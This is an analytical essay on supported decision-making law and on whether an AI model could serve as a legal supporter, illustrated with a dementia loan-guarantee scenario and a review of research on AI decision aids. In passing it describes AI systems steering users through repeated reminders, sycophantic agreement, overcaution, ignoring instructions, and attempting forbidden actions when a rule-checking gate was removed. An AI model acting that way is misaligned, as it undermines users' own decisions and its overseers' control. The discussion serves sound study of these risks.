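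Paperwork is probably only part of the reason these agreements are rare. The agreement with a supporter involves much less paperwork than the co-decision-making agreement but is hardly more common. Hayes Solicitors suggest that few people know about either, and some families may help one another without signing anything.

### Registration, reports and monitors

Ireland checks co-decision-makers much more closely than supporters. A co-decision-maker must be a relative or friend who has had enough personal contact with the person to have earned their trust. Two witnesses must sign the agreement, and at least one must be from outside both immediate families. Before registering the agreement, the service reviews any objections and considers whether the co-decision-maker is suitable, according to the Irish parliament (Oireachtas, 2024).

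After that, the Irish Act requires the co-decision-maker to send the Director a yearly report, which the person must approve. It lists every transaction involving the person's money under the agreement and any expenses the co-decision-maker has claimed. The Director reviews the agreement after about a year and then at least every three years, and must consult both the person and the co-decision-maker. These checks can expose gradual exploitation that the person has not noticed or is afraid to report. But they also let a state official see how she spends her money, and her sister may decide that helping informally is less trouble.

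The New Zealand Law Commission decided against making supporters keep records because the work could discourage volunteers. The government could add the duty later if abuse proved common. British Columbia's Act provides for a monitor, a named person who checks on the representative. A monitor who knows the family may notice things that would not appear on an annual form, but only by asking, which some of the care managers in Massachusetts did not do.

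### Independent advice, complaints and courts

A person who gets all her information from her supporter cannot easily tell when it is slanted. In Ireland, a person appointing a supporter must state that she has read about what the appointment does, or that somebody other than the proposed supporter has explained it to her. The New Zealand Law Commission thinks it is prudent for a supporter with a conflict of interest to arrange help from a disinterested person, but would not require this, to avoid making the system too complex. Independent advice takes time and may cost money. It also does little for someone who already understands the decision but is afraid to refuse.

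Under the Irish Act, anyone may complain in writing about a supporter. The Director has three months to form a view, which can be extended by up to six more. If the complaint is well founded, the Director can ask a court to remove the supporter or, in milder cases, explain the role to the supporter. The Director can also investigate without a complaint, which matters if the supported person is too frightened to make one.

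This process is too slow for many decisions, and Ana's weekend would be long over before it finished. Her brother could also use it to harass the friend who helped her book the room. The grounds for complaint specifically mention undue pressure to sign the agreement but not pressure on later decisions, so someone complaining about the latter would have to argue that the supporter had breached his functions or the Act. In Texas, Public.Law's *Tex. Est. Code Section 1357.056* includes a notice telling people to report suspected abuse, neglect or exploitation by a supporter to a state department. That covers theft better than it covers everyday pressure, such as two weeks of sighing about a coat.

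### Could the law accept an AI supporter?

An AI assistant can be a supporter in the same sense as Ana's friend only if the law allows it and someone is accountable for what it does. The assistant must also know the person it helps, be loyal to her, and notice when she is in distress or under pressure.

The law in these jurisdictions does not currently allow an AI assistant to be a supporter. An Irish supporter must be at least 18, and Public.Law's *Tex. Est. Code Section 1357.002* defines a supporter as "an adult." The company behind the assistant could not take the role either. The New Zealand Law Commission would bar companies, except that a trustee corporation could help with property.

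Legislatures can change definitions, so the reasons for them matter more. The Commission excludes companies because it thinks support depends on a personal relationship. At least one submission, from the New Zealand Down Syndrome Association, favored including organizations and suggested trusts and iwi (Māori tribes). A person may belong to such groups for life, which makes them very different from a software company with millions of customers.

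### Knowledge of the person

Tyshka, Macklem-Zabel and colleagues (2026), in *What's going to happen after I'm gone?*, interviewed 16 parents of adults with intellectual or developmental disabilities who were preparing to live more independently. The parents relied on knowledge that is hard to write down. For example, a parent may know that her son needs a second spoken cue before he starts the laundry, or that his medication will take longer after a difficult morning. The researchers describe this as a skill that parents build over decades, and write that no current tool has been shown to capture it and pass it on.

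Some of this knowledge directly affects decisions. Parents described asking again so that recency bias, the tendency to favor whatever came last, would not hide their child's preference. An assistant that did not know a user had this tendency could list three options, hear the user repeat the third, and book it.

The study may understate how much information an assistant could have about a person. The researchers say voice assistants treat each interaction as largely independent, but an assistant can keep notes from one conversation to the next. Ana has told hers about her letters, her money and her brother for a year, so it may have more information about her finances than her friend does. The study also relies on parents rather than interviews with the adults themselves, and parents have reason to believe that nobody else could understand their child so well. But seven of the adults had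 difficulty speaking, and an assistant that works through language would get much less information from them than from Ana, even though they most need a supporter who knows them well.

### Loyalty and the provider's interests

An assistant may have less of a stake in many family decisions than any relative, since it has no inheritance to protect and will not have to drive Ana to work if she loses her bus pass. But its provider may earn more if Ana subscribes, buys something through the assistant, or keeps talking to it instead of calling her friend. Even if the provider has no stake in her decisions about coats and hotels, it has an interest in how much she relies on the assistant.

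The New Zealand approach would be to disclose the conflict and ask for consent. A page of terms that Ana accepted on her first day would not meet the Commission's standard, because nobody checked whether she understood the terms then or understands them now. The conflict is greater if a care home or a bank supplies the assistant. Ireland does not allow a care home's employee or agent to support a resident unless they are close family. An assistant set up by the home could still answer Ana's questions about moving out, which would create the same danger without breaking that rule.

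Developers have published rules that address some of this. Under Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, which the company uses in training, the models should respect people's right to make decisions that are theirs to make. The constitution rules out influence that exploits psychological weaknesses or bypasses a person's reasoning, and allows appeals to emotion only when they are accurate and relevant. Businesses that build products on Claude may not turn it against users with tactics such as false urgency. Apart from avoiding harm to the company, Claude should give Anthropic's interests no special weight when it advises people. The late 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec forbids the company's models to pursue an agenda of their own by steering users, or to treat revenue for OpenAI as a goal.

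As written, these standards are stricter than the overborne will test and close to Craigie's discursive control. Like discursive control, they have difficulty with true reminders. An assistant could keep telling Ana that she will be cold in January, which is accurate and relevant, until she gives in. Another problem is that a supporter in Texas owes Ana legal duties of loyalty, whereas a constitution or specification is a company's statement of how it wants its models to behave. The company can rewrite it without asking her, and a model may not always follow it.

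### Who answers for the assistant?

Courts can remove human supporters and prosecutors can charge them, but neither can do much to an AI assistant, so a person or company has to be accountable for what it does.

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has prohibited companies from selling or using an AI system that exploits a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The ban applies if the system materially distorts the person's behavior in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to them or someone else. Like the earlier draft that Krook cites, the Act does not require that the provider intended this. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

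The ban depends heavily on what counts as significant harm. Under the European Commission's non-binding guidelines of February 2025, the harm can be physical, psychological or financial, and its significance depends on how severe and lasting it is, whether it is reversible, how vulnerable the person is, and whether small harms add up. An assistant that led Ana to empty her savings account month after month could well meet the threshold. The reminders about the coat would not, even if they stopped her thinking about the sea altogether. Grief is not on the Act's list of vulnerabilities, so the accountant whose husband died last week would probably have to rely on a separate ban on manipulative and deceptive techniques, which has a similar harm threshold. Providers can face penalties under the Act for serious exploitation, but an assistant that complies with it can still be a bad supporter.

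Software can also make someone accountable by requiring a named person to approve certain steps. In *Governed AI-Agent Coordination for Dementia Care*, Medda and Gong (2026) designed a system that coordinates care at home for people with dementia. A language model proposes an action, and a separate program with fixed rules decides whether the action may go ahead. The system may record an event or suggest a review without asking anyone. It may carry out a reversible step that the care plan already permits, such as a reminder. A named person must approve before it shares a summary or starts a professional review. It can never diagnose, change medication, restrain someone or deny them a service.

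Suppose a medication dispenser has no record of a scheduled dose. The person might have taken the medicine elsewhere, or the device might have failed, so the system does not treat the dose as missed. It may send a reminder or ask for confirmation, and it keeps the dose marked as unresolved until someone has dealt with it. If the person has withdrawn consent for the system to contact a relative, it must not do so.

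Medda and Gong tested the design on 18 scripted situations, and it behaved as required in all of them. A simple version that reacted to each event passed two, and a version without memory or fixed rules passed one. When they removed only the rule-checking program, the score fell to 13 and the system attempted five forbidden actions. The test provides useful evidence that the safeguards do what their designers intended, but little evidence about care. The researchers wrote the situations themselves and fixed the proposed action in each one, so the test did not involve a real language model or any patients. The two simpler versions were also designed without most of the features being tested.

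The design controls actions better than advice. A program can block a message to Ana's brother if she has not consented to it, but it cannot easily detect when it has said too much about winter coats, even if each sentence is true and polite.

### Noticing distress and outside pressure

Under the New Zealand proposals, a supporter must refuse to help carry out a decision if she knows, or ought to know, that it results from undue pressure or fraud. She must also refuse if the decision carries a material risk of significant harm and the person cannot understand the decision even with help. She may refuse to help carry out a dangerous decision that the person does understand, but not one that is merely unwise. In every case, she must keep helping the person understand the choices available. To follow these rules, a supporter has to notice fear, confusion and the influence of other people, and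 tell them apart.

An assistant that receives only text can't detect that Ana has been crying, or that she looks at her brother before answering, as a visiting friend could. In the hospital case *Re T*, T said she did not want a blood transfusion just after she had been alone with her mother. If that refusal had been typed into an assistant, the assistant would have lacked that context, and the mother could have typed it herself. Cameras and sensors would provide more context, but they would put Ana under surveillance, and their readings can mislead. Medda and Gong point out that a motion sensor can show that it detected no movement, but not that a person fell.

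Human supporters miss a lot too. Ana's friend may see her once a week, while the assistant hears from her every day and keeps a record of what she wanted before her brother started talking about coats. This is an advantage when the person writes freely and alone, but it doesn't justify assuming that an assistant "ought to know" what a friend in the room would know.

### When there is nobody else

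An AI supporter could be useful even if it is not as good as Ana's friend, because some people never find a human supporter, as in the Sydney and Minnesota programs. The parents in Tyshka and colleagues' study were 66 on average and as old as 78, and most of their adult children still lived with them. Without an assistant, some people in these situations may have a guardian or make a large decision alone.

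An assistant also has qualities that human helpers often lack. It can explain the same letter ten times without showing impatience, and it is available in the middle of the night. Josie, who felt bombarded by her husband's explanations, could stop an assistant's explanations by putting the phone down. Ruby feared that her supporters would leave if she ignored their suggestions, but she could ignore an assistant's suggestions every day without losing its help. Some people already use simpler technology in this way. One woman in Tyshka and colleagues' study asks Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, about the weather and then decides what to wear without asking her mother.

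These are good reasons to let people use assistants and to make them easier to use, but weaker reasons to give an assistant the legal status of a supporter. A person with no relatives also has nobody to notice if the assistant steers her, so she needs the missing safeguards more than Ana does. Unlike an overcautious friend, who affects one person's choices, an overcautious assistant affects the choices of everyone who uses it, and an update can change its manner overnight. There is also a political risk, because a government that could count an assistant as a supporter would have less reason to pay for human ones, who spent many hours on each person in the pilots.

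### Which safeguards carry over

Some of the safeguards on human supporters would work at least as well on an assistant, and others would hardly work at all.

| Safeguard | Nearest equivalent for an assistant | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Choice and dismissal | The person picks the assistant and can stop using it | Little choice if a care home or bank supplies it, or if her records cannot move with her |
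| Several supporters | A second assistant, or a human supporter | Assistants built on the same model may share the same errors |
| Exclusion for conflicts | A ban on advice about the provider's own products | The provider's interest in her continued use remains |
| Written scope | Permissions that software enforces | Control over how it frames advice |
| Monitor and reports | A complete log of conversations | Someone she trusts to read it, and her privacy if they do |
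| Independent advice | A referral to a person | Any assurance that such a person exists |
| Registration | Approval of a product | A check that it suits this person, and that updates have not changed it |
| Complaints | The provider or a regulator | An official who can look into one relationship and repair it |
| Court review | Claims against the company | A supporter whom the court can question, remove or punish |

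The written limits on a supporter's role are the safeguard that improves most when the supporter is an AI assistant, because a program can make a forbidden payment impossible, while a human supporter can ignore the agreement. A log is also better evidence of a conversation than two people's memories, although Ana may not want anyone to read what she wrote at three in the morning.

Two safeguards on human supporters have no real equivalent for an AI assistant. One is the check, which Ireland requires for co-decision-makers, that a supporter and the person they support have a relationship of trust. The other is personal responsibility, because the assistant has nothing to lose if it behaves badly. Conflicts of interest also can't be fully excluded while the company that runs the assistant profits from its use. A public body or a charity could run one instead, which would remove the sales motive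 but could leave other conflicts. For example, a government that pays for disability services has its own reasons to prefer some decisions to others.

### Tool, informal aid or recognized supporter

An assistant could play any of three roles in a decision like Ana's. In the first, her friend uses it as a tool, for example to put the hotel's cancellation terms into plain language. The friend, who knows Ana, remains the supporter and is responsible for the help she gives. She still has to check the result, because she is responsible for anything missing from what she passes on, even if the assistant left it out. She also needs Ana's permission before she copies a bank letter into the assistant. The New Zealand proposals would require supporters to keep such information confidential unless the person consents to its disclosure.

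In the second role, Ana uses the assistant as she might use a search engine or ask a knowledgeable neighbor. She needs no agreement for this, and the decision is already legally hers. In England and Wales, an assistant's explanation could be one of the "practicable steps" that others must try before they treat a person as unable to decide. The assistant has no legal authority over her affairs, but she has less protection than she would with a recognized supporter, because her protection comes mostly from consumer law, rules such as the AI Act, and the provider's own standards.

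In the third role, the law would recognize the assistant as her supporter. This would give the assistant more power but add little to its help, since it can already explain her letters. Under the New Zealand proposals, a formal supporter's main power is access to confidential information. In Ireland, a supporter also helps obtain the person's information and tries to ensure that others act on her decisions. If an assistant held this role, a hospital or bank might have to release her records to a company whose loyalty nobody had tested, and might accept a message from the assistant as proof of what she wants.

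The first two roles are justified now, with the ordinary caution any influential adviser deserves. The third is not, even for people who have nobody else. They would be better served by a paid human supporter who is independent of their other services and uses an assistant to save time. If no such supporter is available, they can still use an assistant informally, and a judge considering guardianship can take into account how well they manage with it.

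## How an assistant modeled on a supporter would help with a decision

An assistant with no legal role can still follow the habits of a good supporter, but few AI decision tools are built to do so. *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual design as one that recommends an option and leaves the user to accept or reject it.

Suppose Maureen, who is 76 and has mild dementia, lives alone in a house she owns and has $40,000 in savings. Her son Paul wants to borrow $25,000 to open a bicycle repair shop. The bank will lend it only if someone guarantees the loan, which means promising to repay it if he doesn't. Paul has emailed Maureen the form and asked her to sign it by Friday. She asks her assistant whether she should.

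### Nine behaviors

A developer could turn a human supporter's tasks into instructions specific enough to test:

1. Ask what the decision is and whose it is, including whether anyone else has a legal say in it.
2. Ask what matters to the person before naming any option.
3. Show every realistic option, including doing nothing and any option that looks unwise. If there are too many to take in at once, say how many there are and show two or three at a time.
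4. Match the person's language and pace, with short sentences and one question per message.
5. Check understanding by asking her to explain the main consequence in her own words. If she gets it wrong, explain it differently and ask again.
6. Give an opinion only when she asks for one. Correct a factual mistake whether or not she asks.
7. Allow time, and find out which deadlines are real.
8. Record her choice and her reasons in her own words, with the date, where she can read, change or delete them.
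9. Act only on a confirmed choice. Show her exactly what will happen and wait for a clear yes.

The assistant asks about wishes before options, following the La Trobe framework, in which supporters leave money and risk aside at first. Under the sixth instruction, the assistant gives Maureen its opinion only if she asks, which is one position in the dispute about neutrality.

### When the recommendation comes first

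A recommendation-first assistant advises Maureen not to sign. It explains that she might have to repay the whole loan, and suggests giving Paul a small sum instead. She can read this in a few seconds, and plenty of financial advisers would agree with it. But the assistant hasn't asked how much money she has, or how she would feel about losing some of it for Paul's sake.

Maureen writes back that Paul has never let her down and that she would love to see him in his own shop. The assistant might repeat its warning until she gives up. Or it might switch to praising her for believing in her son, which would be sycophancy (agreeing with a user against the evidence). Either way, she still wouldn't know what a guarantee is.

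She then asks the assistant to help her reply to Paul and sends the polite refusal it drafts. When he phones that evening to ask why, she can't tell him, because she never had reasons of her own and has forgotten the ones the assistant gave.

Recommending first makes most sense when there is a right answer to find. The abstract of *AI-assisted rational decision-making* (2026), a philosophy article, separates easy choices from hard ones. The article accepts that AI can make easy choices faster and more accurate. In a hard choice, neither option is better than the other, and the article argues that if a person's values don't settle the matter, AI assistance doesn't change that. Maureen's decision contains both kinds of question. The assistant can help her check what the form commits her to, which is a matter of fact, but it can't look up how much of her savings Paul's shop is worth to her.

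### The same loan with a supporter-style assistant

The supporter-style assistant starts by asking whether Paul wants Maureen to lend him money or to promise the bank that she will pay if he doesn't. Maureen isn't sure, so she pastes in the form. The assistant explains that the form is a guarantee and that Paul can't give it for her. It asks whether anyone has legal authority over her money, and she answers, "Paul does all that." The assistant could go wrong here by treating the decision as Paul's. It may be that he only pays her phone bill. If he does hold a power of attorney, he has a conflict of interest, and she needs help from somebody else.

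The assistant then asks what matters to her. She writes that she wants Paul to have his chance and that she never wants to leave her house. The wording of the question can distort her answer. She would probably write about risk if asked what worried her, and about Paul if asked about him. The assistant could also wrongly assume that these two wishes are all that matter to her, when she may have left out that she dreads a quarrel.

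Next, the assistant explains that if Paul stops paying, the bank can ask Maureen for everything he still owes, up to $25,000 plus interest. If she doesn't pay, the bank can take her to court. A sentence such as "You are helping Paul get his loan" would be easier to read, but it would leave out the risk to her.

The assistant tells Maureen that she has six options and first shows her two, signing the form as it stands and saying no. When she is ready, it shows her the other four. She could offer to guarantee a smaller amount, give Paul money she can spare, ask him to find another guarantor, or see a lawyer before she decides. A developer who wanted to avoid blame might build an assistant that left out signing or made it sound as bad as possible. Maureen might favor whichever option she read last, so the assistant should offer to show the options again in a different order.

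To check her understanding, the assistant asks what would happen if the shop closed next March. She thinks the bank would take back Paul's tools. The assistant explains again, this time with figures. If Paul still owed $20,000, the bank could ask her for all of it, which is half her savings. She then explains it correctly. Asking about an imagined event checks her understanding better than asking her to repeat the explanation, which she could copy from the message above. Still, one correct answer doesn't show that she will remember the explanation tomorrow, and several questions in a row could feel like an exam.

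Maureen asks what the assistant would do. It replies that it would not promise so much that she could no longer afford to run the house, because she said she wants to stay there. It adds that someone who cared more about the shop could reasonably sign for the full amount. The conversation could easily turn into the recommendation-first version at this point, because she is tired and an opinion gives her a way to stop thinking.

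The assistant points out that the form doesn't mention Friday and suggests asking the bank whether it has a deadline. She decides to sleep on it. (Whether Paul's deadline is a sign of undue influence is a separate question.) Pausing helps only if she comes back to the decision. If the assistant kept suggesting that she take another day, Paul could lose the lease on his shop, and the assistant would then have made the decision for her.

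On Thursday she reads the explanation again and says she will guarantee $10,000, if the bank accepts that. The assistant saves her reason as she typed it: "I want him to have his chance but I'm not leaving this house." A summary such as "prioritizes housing security" would leave out her wish to help Paul. The note also creates a privacy risk, because Paul could read it if he helps her with her tablet.

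Finally, the assistant shows her a message to the bank and sends it once she approves it. It doesn't sign anything for her. Her approval is a weak safeguard if she presses yes out of habit or if Paul is holding the tablet. If she had chosen to guarantee the full $25,000 and understood what that meant, the assistant would have helped her do that instead.

### Starting from the person's own reasoning

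Researchers have tested parts of this design separately, mostly on people without cognitive disabilities. *Balancing Safety and Autonomy* (2026) covered 45 people with cognitive impairment, 14 of them through interviews with caregivers, but it examined how AI health systems intervene to protect users.

Reicherts and colleagues compared the two styles most directly. Their 21 participants, 18 of whom had invested in exchange-traded funds, built an imaginary portfolio from 31 such funds for a cautious 40-year-old. They made their first investments without help, then used two assistants, both built on GPT-4o, in random order over two later rounds. RecommendAI had a button that produced a list of funds to buy or sell. With ExtendAI, participants wrote down their plan and reasons, and the assistant returned the text with comments in bold about gaps and risks. Its developers instructed it not to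 recommend particular funds.

Participants took 45 percent of their trades directly from RecommendAI's list. With ExtendAI, 23 percent of their trades differed from the plan they had written. They spread their money over an average of three more countries after using ExtendAI, compared with 2.3 more after RecommendAI, but their portfolios were slightly better balanced across industries after RecommendAI. These differences are weak evidence that ExtendAI led to better portfolios, because they are small, the results varied widely between people, and the researchers did not test the differences for statistical significance.

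With RecommendAI, 86 percent of participants felt confident in their decisions, but only 43 percent were satisfied once they saw how the investments had turned out. With ExtendAI, both figures were 67 percent. The researchers had invented the market prices, so the outcomes don't show who invested wisely. But the gap between confidence and satisfaction with RecommendAI suggests that a recommendation can make people surer of a decision than their understanding justifies. One participant said they followed RecommendAI "without thinking too much about it."

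Because ExtendAI built on what people had already written, it often gave them nothing new, and some read its comments as approval. One said he had been "looking for sentences confirming my strategy." A supporter-style assistant would have the same weakness. In early trials, ExtendAI's model also sometimes recommended specific funds even though it was instructed not to, so developers can't assume that an assistant will withhold its opinion when told to.

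Timing may explain some of the disappointment. *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* (2025), which draws lessons from the same experiment, warns that an early recommendation can anchor people and inhibit their own reasoning. It suggests helping when someone has a rough idea but is still working out the pros and cons. Participants who had put a lot of effort into a plan tended to defend it. The best time to help Maureen is after she has said what she wants and before she has promised Paul anything.

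These participants averaged 30 years old and could write several sentences about investment strategy, but some still found it hard to put their reasons into words. Maureen would probably find it harder, so her assistant asks short questions instead of having her write an essay.

The program "It's my life! I choose it" is closer to her situation. *Technologies to support self-determination for people with intellectual disability and ASD* (Laronze, Landuran and N'Kaoua, 2025) describes how it first teaches users what a choice is, then asks about their past, their present and what is important to them, and finally about their plans for housing, work, relationships and leisure. After using it, adults with Down syndrome produced richer life plans and reported more self-determination and less worry. These results support asking people with intellectual disabilities about their values first. But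 the researchers compared the same people before and after, so some of the improvement may have come from the attention they received or from practice in talking about their future.

### Finding the options

Maureen might never have thought of offering a smaller guarantee. Coming up with options depends on memory, so an assistant that suggests them could be most helpful to people with poor memory.

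Ishibashi, Tamura and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Compensates for Age-Related Cognitive Decline in Decision Making*, studied this with 56 younger adults (average age 21) and 74 older adults (average age 74). Each participant chose a song for a road trip and another for a journey in a spacecraft. First, they had five minutes to write down songs from memory and pick one. Then they answered questions about their taste in music, and GPT-4o suggested five songs to choose from, with more if none suited them.

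Both age groups found choosing easier with the AI's suggestions, particularly for the unfamiliar trip through space, but their satisfaction did not change. Without the AI, older people with lower scores on cognitive tests found the road-trip choice harder and were less satisfied with their song for the space trip. With the AI, both links disappeared.

The result favors asking people what they like and then giving them a shortlist, as the supporter-style assistant does. However, everyone chose without AI first, so practice may have made the second round easier. Participants also couldn't use the internet in the first round, so the comparison was between an AI shortlist and unaided memory, not a playlist or a friend. No participant showed signs of dementia, and choosing the wrong song wouldn't cause anyone to lose their home. A shortlist based on Maureen's tastes could leave out the option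 she most needs to hear about, so the third instruction requires the assistant to tell her how many options there are.

### Opinions and sycophancy

An assistant's opinion can change people's minds even on moral questions. In Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues' *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), 56 younger and 74 older adults considered two versions of the trolley problem. They judged whether it was appropriate to sacrifice one person to save five, either by pulling a switch or by pushing a man off a footbridge. After reading aloud an argument by ChatGPT for the opposite answer, 32 percent reversed their judgment in the switch case and 37 percent in the footbridge case.

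The researchers had prepared arguments for both sides, and people moved toward whichever side the AI argued. Older participants shifted further than younger ones in the switch case. In the footbridge case, older people who reversed their judgment had lower scores on nearly all the cognitive tests than those who did not. General trust in AI made no difference, so asking Maureen whether she trusts her assistant would not reveal how easily it could sway her.

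These results don't show that AI is more persuasive than a person, because no participant heard the same arguments from a human. It is also reasonable to change one's mind after hearing a good argument. But the participants had no history of dementia and no personal stake in the trolley dilemma. If an unrequested argument can reverse a third of such judgments, an assistant should be slow to volunteer one to Maureen. Once she asks, it should tell her the opposing arguments.

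Staying silent about opinions does not excuse an assistant for leaving a false belief alone. Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025), in *HumanAgencyBench*, measured both kinds of behavior. They used one language model to write 500 simulated requests for each of six behaviors, and another to mark the replies of 25 assistants against a list of faults. Four of the six bear directly on the loan:

| Behavior tested | What the simulated user did | Average score | How the assistants differed |
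|---|---|---|---|
| Asking clarifying questions | Left out crucial information | 24% | 12 older models scored under 10%, and four of the newest scored 62 to 81% |
| Deferring important decisions | Asked the model to make a major life decision | 39% | From 60% for Anthropic's models to 18% for xAI's |
| Avoiding value manipulation | Put an unusual value ahead of a benefit such as money | 42% | From 56% for Meta's models to 25% for Anthropic's |
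| Correcting misinformation | Included one false statement in a long paragraph | 40% | xAI's models scored highest, at 51% |

The newest of these models date from 2025, and developers have since replaced them, so the scores are weak evidence of how often a current assistant would fail. The pattern across behaviors is more useful because it shows that a developer can't test one behavior and assume a model will do as well on the others. Anthropic's models did best overall but worst at accepting a user's unusual values, and xAI's were best at correcting false statements but worst at leaving major decisions to the user.

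The misinformation test comes closest to measuring sycophancy. Most assistants neither repeated the false statement nor mentioned it. If Maureen wrote in passing that the bank would only take Paul's tools, an assistant that ignored this would be polite but leave her with a dangerous mistake. Supporter-style assistants may be especially prone to this because they invite people to talk about their hopes and then build on the answers, which gives them more to agree with. An assistant has to respect Maureen's wish for Paul to have his chance, which is hers to define, while correcting her false belief about the tools.

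Sturgeon and colleagues would probably mark down the answer Maureen received when she asked for an opinion. In their test of major decisions, the typical reply expressed hesitation but then recommended a course of action, which they counted as a fault. Their rule against recommending is safer for someone who will do whatever the assistant suggests. But if her assistant refused to answer, Maureen could go to another one that answers at once.

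The requests were single messages from simulated users. Sturgeon and colleagues also had 468 people mark some of the replies. The AI's marks matched these people's average moderately well, and better than individual people's marks matched one another. This supports the AI's marking, but the requests did not come from people with dementia, and a single message can't show whether an assistant gives way when a user insists for the third time.

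### Does simplified text keep its meaning?

The fourth instruction depends on rewriting a legal form without losing anything important. A randomized study by Google, *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues, 2025), suggests that simplifying texts modestly improves comprehension. The 4,563 adults in the study read original texts, versions simplified by Gemini models, or both. Readers of the simplified texts answered 48.2 percent of questions correctly, compared with 44.3 percent for the originals. The gain was 14.6 percentage points for biomedical articles, 5.5 for finance and 3.5 for law.

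Readers of the simplified texts also felt more confident, although they still got more than half the questions wrong. This is a good reason to ask Maureen to explain the guarantee in her own words, because she might say she understands it and be mistaken. The study's participants came from the general public, so it doesn't show how much simplification would help her.

To build the tool, Guidroz and colleagues used a model that split each original into separate claims and looked for every claim in the simplified version. It penalized claims that had disappeared, claims that had changed, and claims that the rewriting had added. Maureen's form might contain four important claims:

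- she owes whatever Paul fails to pay, up to $25,000;
- she also owes interest and the bank's costs;
- the bank can come to her without suing Paul first;
- the promise lasts until he has repaid the loan.

The sentence "You agree to help if Paul can't pay" leaves out part of the first claim. A check of this kind would flag the omission before she read the sentence.

Other evidence on lost meaning is mixed. *Improving patient communication and understanding of medical reports through text simplification* reports that ChatGPT simplified five medical texts ten times each without losing any relevant content. Thakur's *The Accessibility Illusion* gives examples from academic finance in which GPT-4 replaced "bounded rationality" (deciding with limited time and information) with "limited thinking ability." The examples involve an old model and no disabled readers, but they show how a simpler phrase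 can be wrong and insulting.

A summary can also lose a message's tone. If Maureen pasted in Paul's email with the form, a flat summary could hide that he sounded desperate or angry. Bezobrazova, Sokova and Orăsan (2026) tested whether language models could simplify social media posts for adults with intellectual disabilities without changing their emotional content, and found that many posts kept the same emotions. When a message comes from someone who wants her signature, it would be safer for the assistant to show her the original alongside the summary.

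Professionals who write for disabled readers are wary of relying on AI. In *Beyond Readability Metrics*, Kumar, Glazko and colleagues (2026) held discussions with 11 practitioners at three American disability organizations, one of whom had an intellectual or developmental disability. Those who used AI treated its text as a draft that a person had to check completely, and one organization had stopped using it because the quality was poor. The Autistic Self Advocacy Network opposes any use of generative AI to write plain-language material. Maureen would usually have no expert to check her assistant's summary, and she is using the summary because she finds the original hard to read.

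The same researchers analyzed plain-language documents from four organizations and found that they required about a tenth-grade reading level on average, although published guidelines recommend between third and eighth grade. The practitioners still thought their documents served readers well because they explained terms and kept necessary detail. An assistant trained only to lower its reading level could leave out those explanations and details. But Kumar and colleagues did not test whether readers with intellectual disabilities understood the documents, so the practitioners may be too optimistic.

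Direct tests with such readers are small. *MTCAI* (2026) describes an AI tool that rewrote medical summaries at about a second-grade level. All five of the adults with intellectual and developmental disabilities who tried it preferred the simplified reports and, according to the researchers, understood them better. Wilson, Irvine and colleagues (2026) reviewed 29 studies of health information in Easy Read, a format with short sentences and pictures that is usually written by people rather than AI. People with intellectual disabilities valued Easy Read and having someone go through it with them, but there was little good evidence that it worked. The typical study included only seven people with intellectual disabilities. Simple wording is worth using with Maureen, but an assistant should treat it as the start of an explanation and then find out what she has understood.

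### Remembering what someone wanted

Maureen finds it increasingly difficult to remember things, but an assistant with memory can remind her on Thursday what she decided on Wednesday and why, so that she doesn't have to start again. It can also bring up facts relevant to the loan that someone who had just met her wouldn't know, such as that she lent Paul $3,000 in the spring and he paid it back on time.

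The same memory can hold her to a view she no longer has. Suppose Maureen wrote in March, after an argument, that she would never help Paul with money again. They made up in June. In October the assistant finds the March message, infers that she doesn't want to lend to family, and puts refusal at the top of her options. If she sees the message, she may not remember the argument. She may decide that the assistant's memory is better than hers, which is often true, and that she must have had a good reason.

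*ReLay* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on personalization from 50 American adults who read summaries of medical research. They understood more when they asked a chatbot questions and then read a summary it wrote for them than when they read an expert's summary. However, they always read the expert's summary first, and asking questions may have helped as much as the tailoring. The researchers gave models a reader's profile or past interactions, which could increase the risk of false content and of reinforcing the reader's existing biases. The sessions were typically a few days apart, so the study could not show what happens when someone's wishes change over months. The researchers did not specifically recruit people with cognitive disabilities.

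An assistant could quote an old preference back to the user, with its date, and ask about it instead of acting on it. It might tell Maureen that in March, after a disagreement, she wrote that she would not help Paul with money, and ask whether she still feels that way. If she says no, her new answer replaces the old one. The assistant should never use the March message to remove or reorder options without telling her, because she can't correct an influence she doesn't know about.

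This rule gives priority to her current wishes, which can be uncomfortable. If Maureen has said for 20 years that she would never risk the house and suddenly wants to, she may have changed her mind, or she may have forgotten what a guarantee is. Her explanation of the consequences is a better guide to which it is than her memory of the old wish. If she can say that she might lose half her savings and wants to go ahead anyway, the assistant should record a change of mind. If she still thinks the bank would only take the tools, the assistant should explain the consequences further.

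### Is it too slow and tiring?

One objection is that Maureen asked a simple question and got a two-day conversation. People with dementia tire easily, and she may feel abandoned, like the patients whose doctors withheld their recommendations.

Participants in Reicherts and colleagues' study spent about twice as long with ExtendAI as with RecommendAI (17.5 minutes on average, compared with 8.6) and rated it slightly more demanding (57 compared with 53 on a 100-point scale of effort). Even among these investors, who enjoyed the subject, eleven preferred RecommendAI and ten preferred ExtendAI. ExtendAI's benefits were subtle enough that many users didn't notice them, so a company could easily conclude from its customers' ratings that it should drop the questions.

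However, nearly all of the extra time was spent writing out a plan, which took more than eight minutes. An assistant can get much of the same information by asking short questions that the user answers aloud. *Helping the Helper* (2026) gives some reason to think older people can do this. Its 34 participants, aged 63 to 91, needed help with technology problems and reported that they were well able to answer a language model's follow-up questions. But describing a faulty phone is easier than explaining how much a son's happiness matters, and the study did not focus on people with dementia.

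The questions could also fail as a safeguard if Maureen is exhausted. By the ninth, she might say yes just so that she can go to bed.

The length of the process should therefore depend on what she could lose and whether she can undo it, not on her diagnosis, because caution triggered by a diagnosis takes decisions away from people. If she asks when the next bus leaves, the assistant should tell her. If she wants a song for a car journey, it can suggest five. If she asks for a quick opinion about the guarantee, the assistant should give one, because insisting on the full process would also override her wishes. But before the assistant sends anything to the bank, she should have to explain what she is promising and confirm the exact message. If she is too tired for that, the message can wait until morning, since only Paul has mentioned a Friday deadline.

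## When protecting users takes decisions away from them

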